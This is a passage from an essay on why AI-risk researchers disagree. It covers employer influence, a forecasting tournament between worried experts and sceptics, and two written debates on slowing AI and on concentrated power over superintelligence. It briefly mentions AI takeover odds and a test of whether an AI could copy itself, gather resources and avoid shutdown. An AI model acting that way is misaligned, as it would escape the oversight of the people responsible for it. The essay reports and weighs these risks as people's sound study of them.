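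The most awkward explanation is that the participants' jobs influence their views. Many moderates work or have worked for AI companies, and they would find it uncomfortable to conclude that their employer is about to kill everyone. People at MIRI have a similar difficulty because they have spent their careers on the view that alignment is extraordinarily hard. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) repeated his disclaimer about working at Anthropic. The disclaimer gives readers a reason for caution, but the essay treats the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and the ability to estimate risk.

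Money alone doesn't explain the estimates people have given on record. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI. In his November 2026 lectures, he said the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He gave about the same figure in 2023 for takeover by human-built systems if people made no effort to prevent it. He also thinks people should probably slow down now.

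David Dalrymple, who directs a programme at a British government research agency, moved the other way without working for an AI company. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer. Garriga-Alonso, who is also hopeful, gave up a safety job.

These few people all chose to state their views in public, and pressure from employers may affect others less visibly. Companies may also attract researchers who are already hopeful, since someone who expects present methods to kill everyone is unlikely to join a company that uses them. That would produce the same split between MIRI and the companies without changing anyone's mind.

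### Slower formats

Some exchanges took place without an audience or time pressure. The summary that Karnofsky and Soares revised together explains what would change their minds more clearly than any of the chat logs do, though their main disagreement remained.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate attempt and published the results in 2024. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were AI experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks, and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

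The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would show by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty.

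The gap in this project was much wider than the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because most moderates would have belonged to the worried group. But the result is hard to blame on haste or showmanship. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, as the worried group expected AI to become powerful and dangerous much faster than the sceptics did.

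In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), the LessWrong writers Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private, revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop, and then published the final versions. They wrote that they had convinced each other on many points and that their positions had "converged a lot".

cousin_it argued that activism to slow AI down is undervalued, because the companies move faster than society does. One of the examples was Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner who made cars safer without ever working on car technology. Herd thought the answer depends on the project, and built simple mathematical models with a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. They also considered the possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment, so that the public sees fewer warnings.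 They ended by recommending work on both.

Herd and cousin_it had already used the same process on another question, whether it would be safe for powerful AI to obey one person or a few people, and had not converged. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd described cousin_it's view, that such a future would probably be terrible, as the common one. Herd was guardedly optimistic because he thinks people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best circumstances possible.

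A critic read Herd's argument as assuming that the ruler is equally likely each day to ask the AI for help in growing wiser. If the daily chance is one in 10,000, he will more likely than not have asked within 19 years. But if power makes people complacent, and the daily chance halves every year, the chance that he ever asks is at most about 7%. Nobody has ever held such power, so there is no evidence to show which assumption is right.

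Both debates had the same authors and used the same method, so the difference in outcome probably came from the question. When the question was how to split money between two good causes, there were answers in the middle, and each writer could accept part of the other's case without changing their view of the future. The question of what an all-powerful ruler would become allows no such compromise. Most debates between pessimists and moderates are like the second one, because they are about how something would behave in conditions nobody has observed.

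Even in the successful exchange, Herd and cousin_it did not settle the question that had stalled Ngo, Soares and Christiano. Herd's top priority is research into whether alignment results from present systems predict anything about superhuman ones. Herd thinks people are mostly guessing at the moment.
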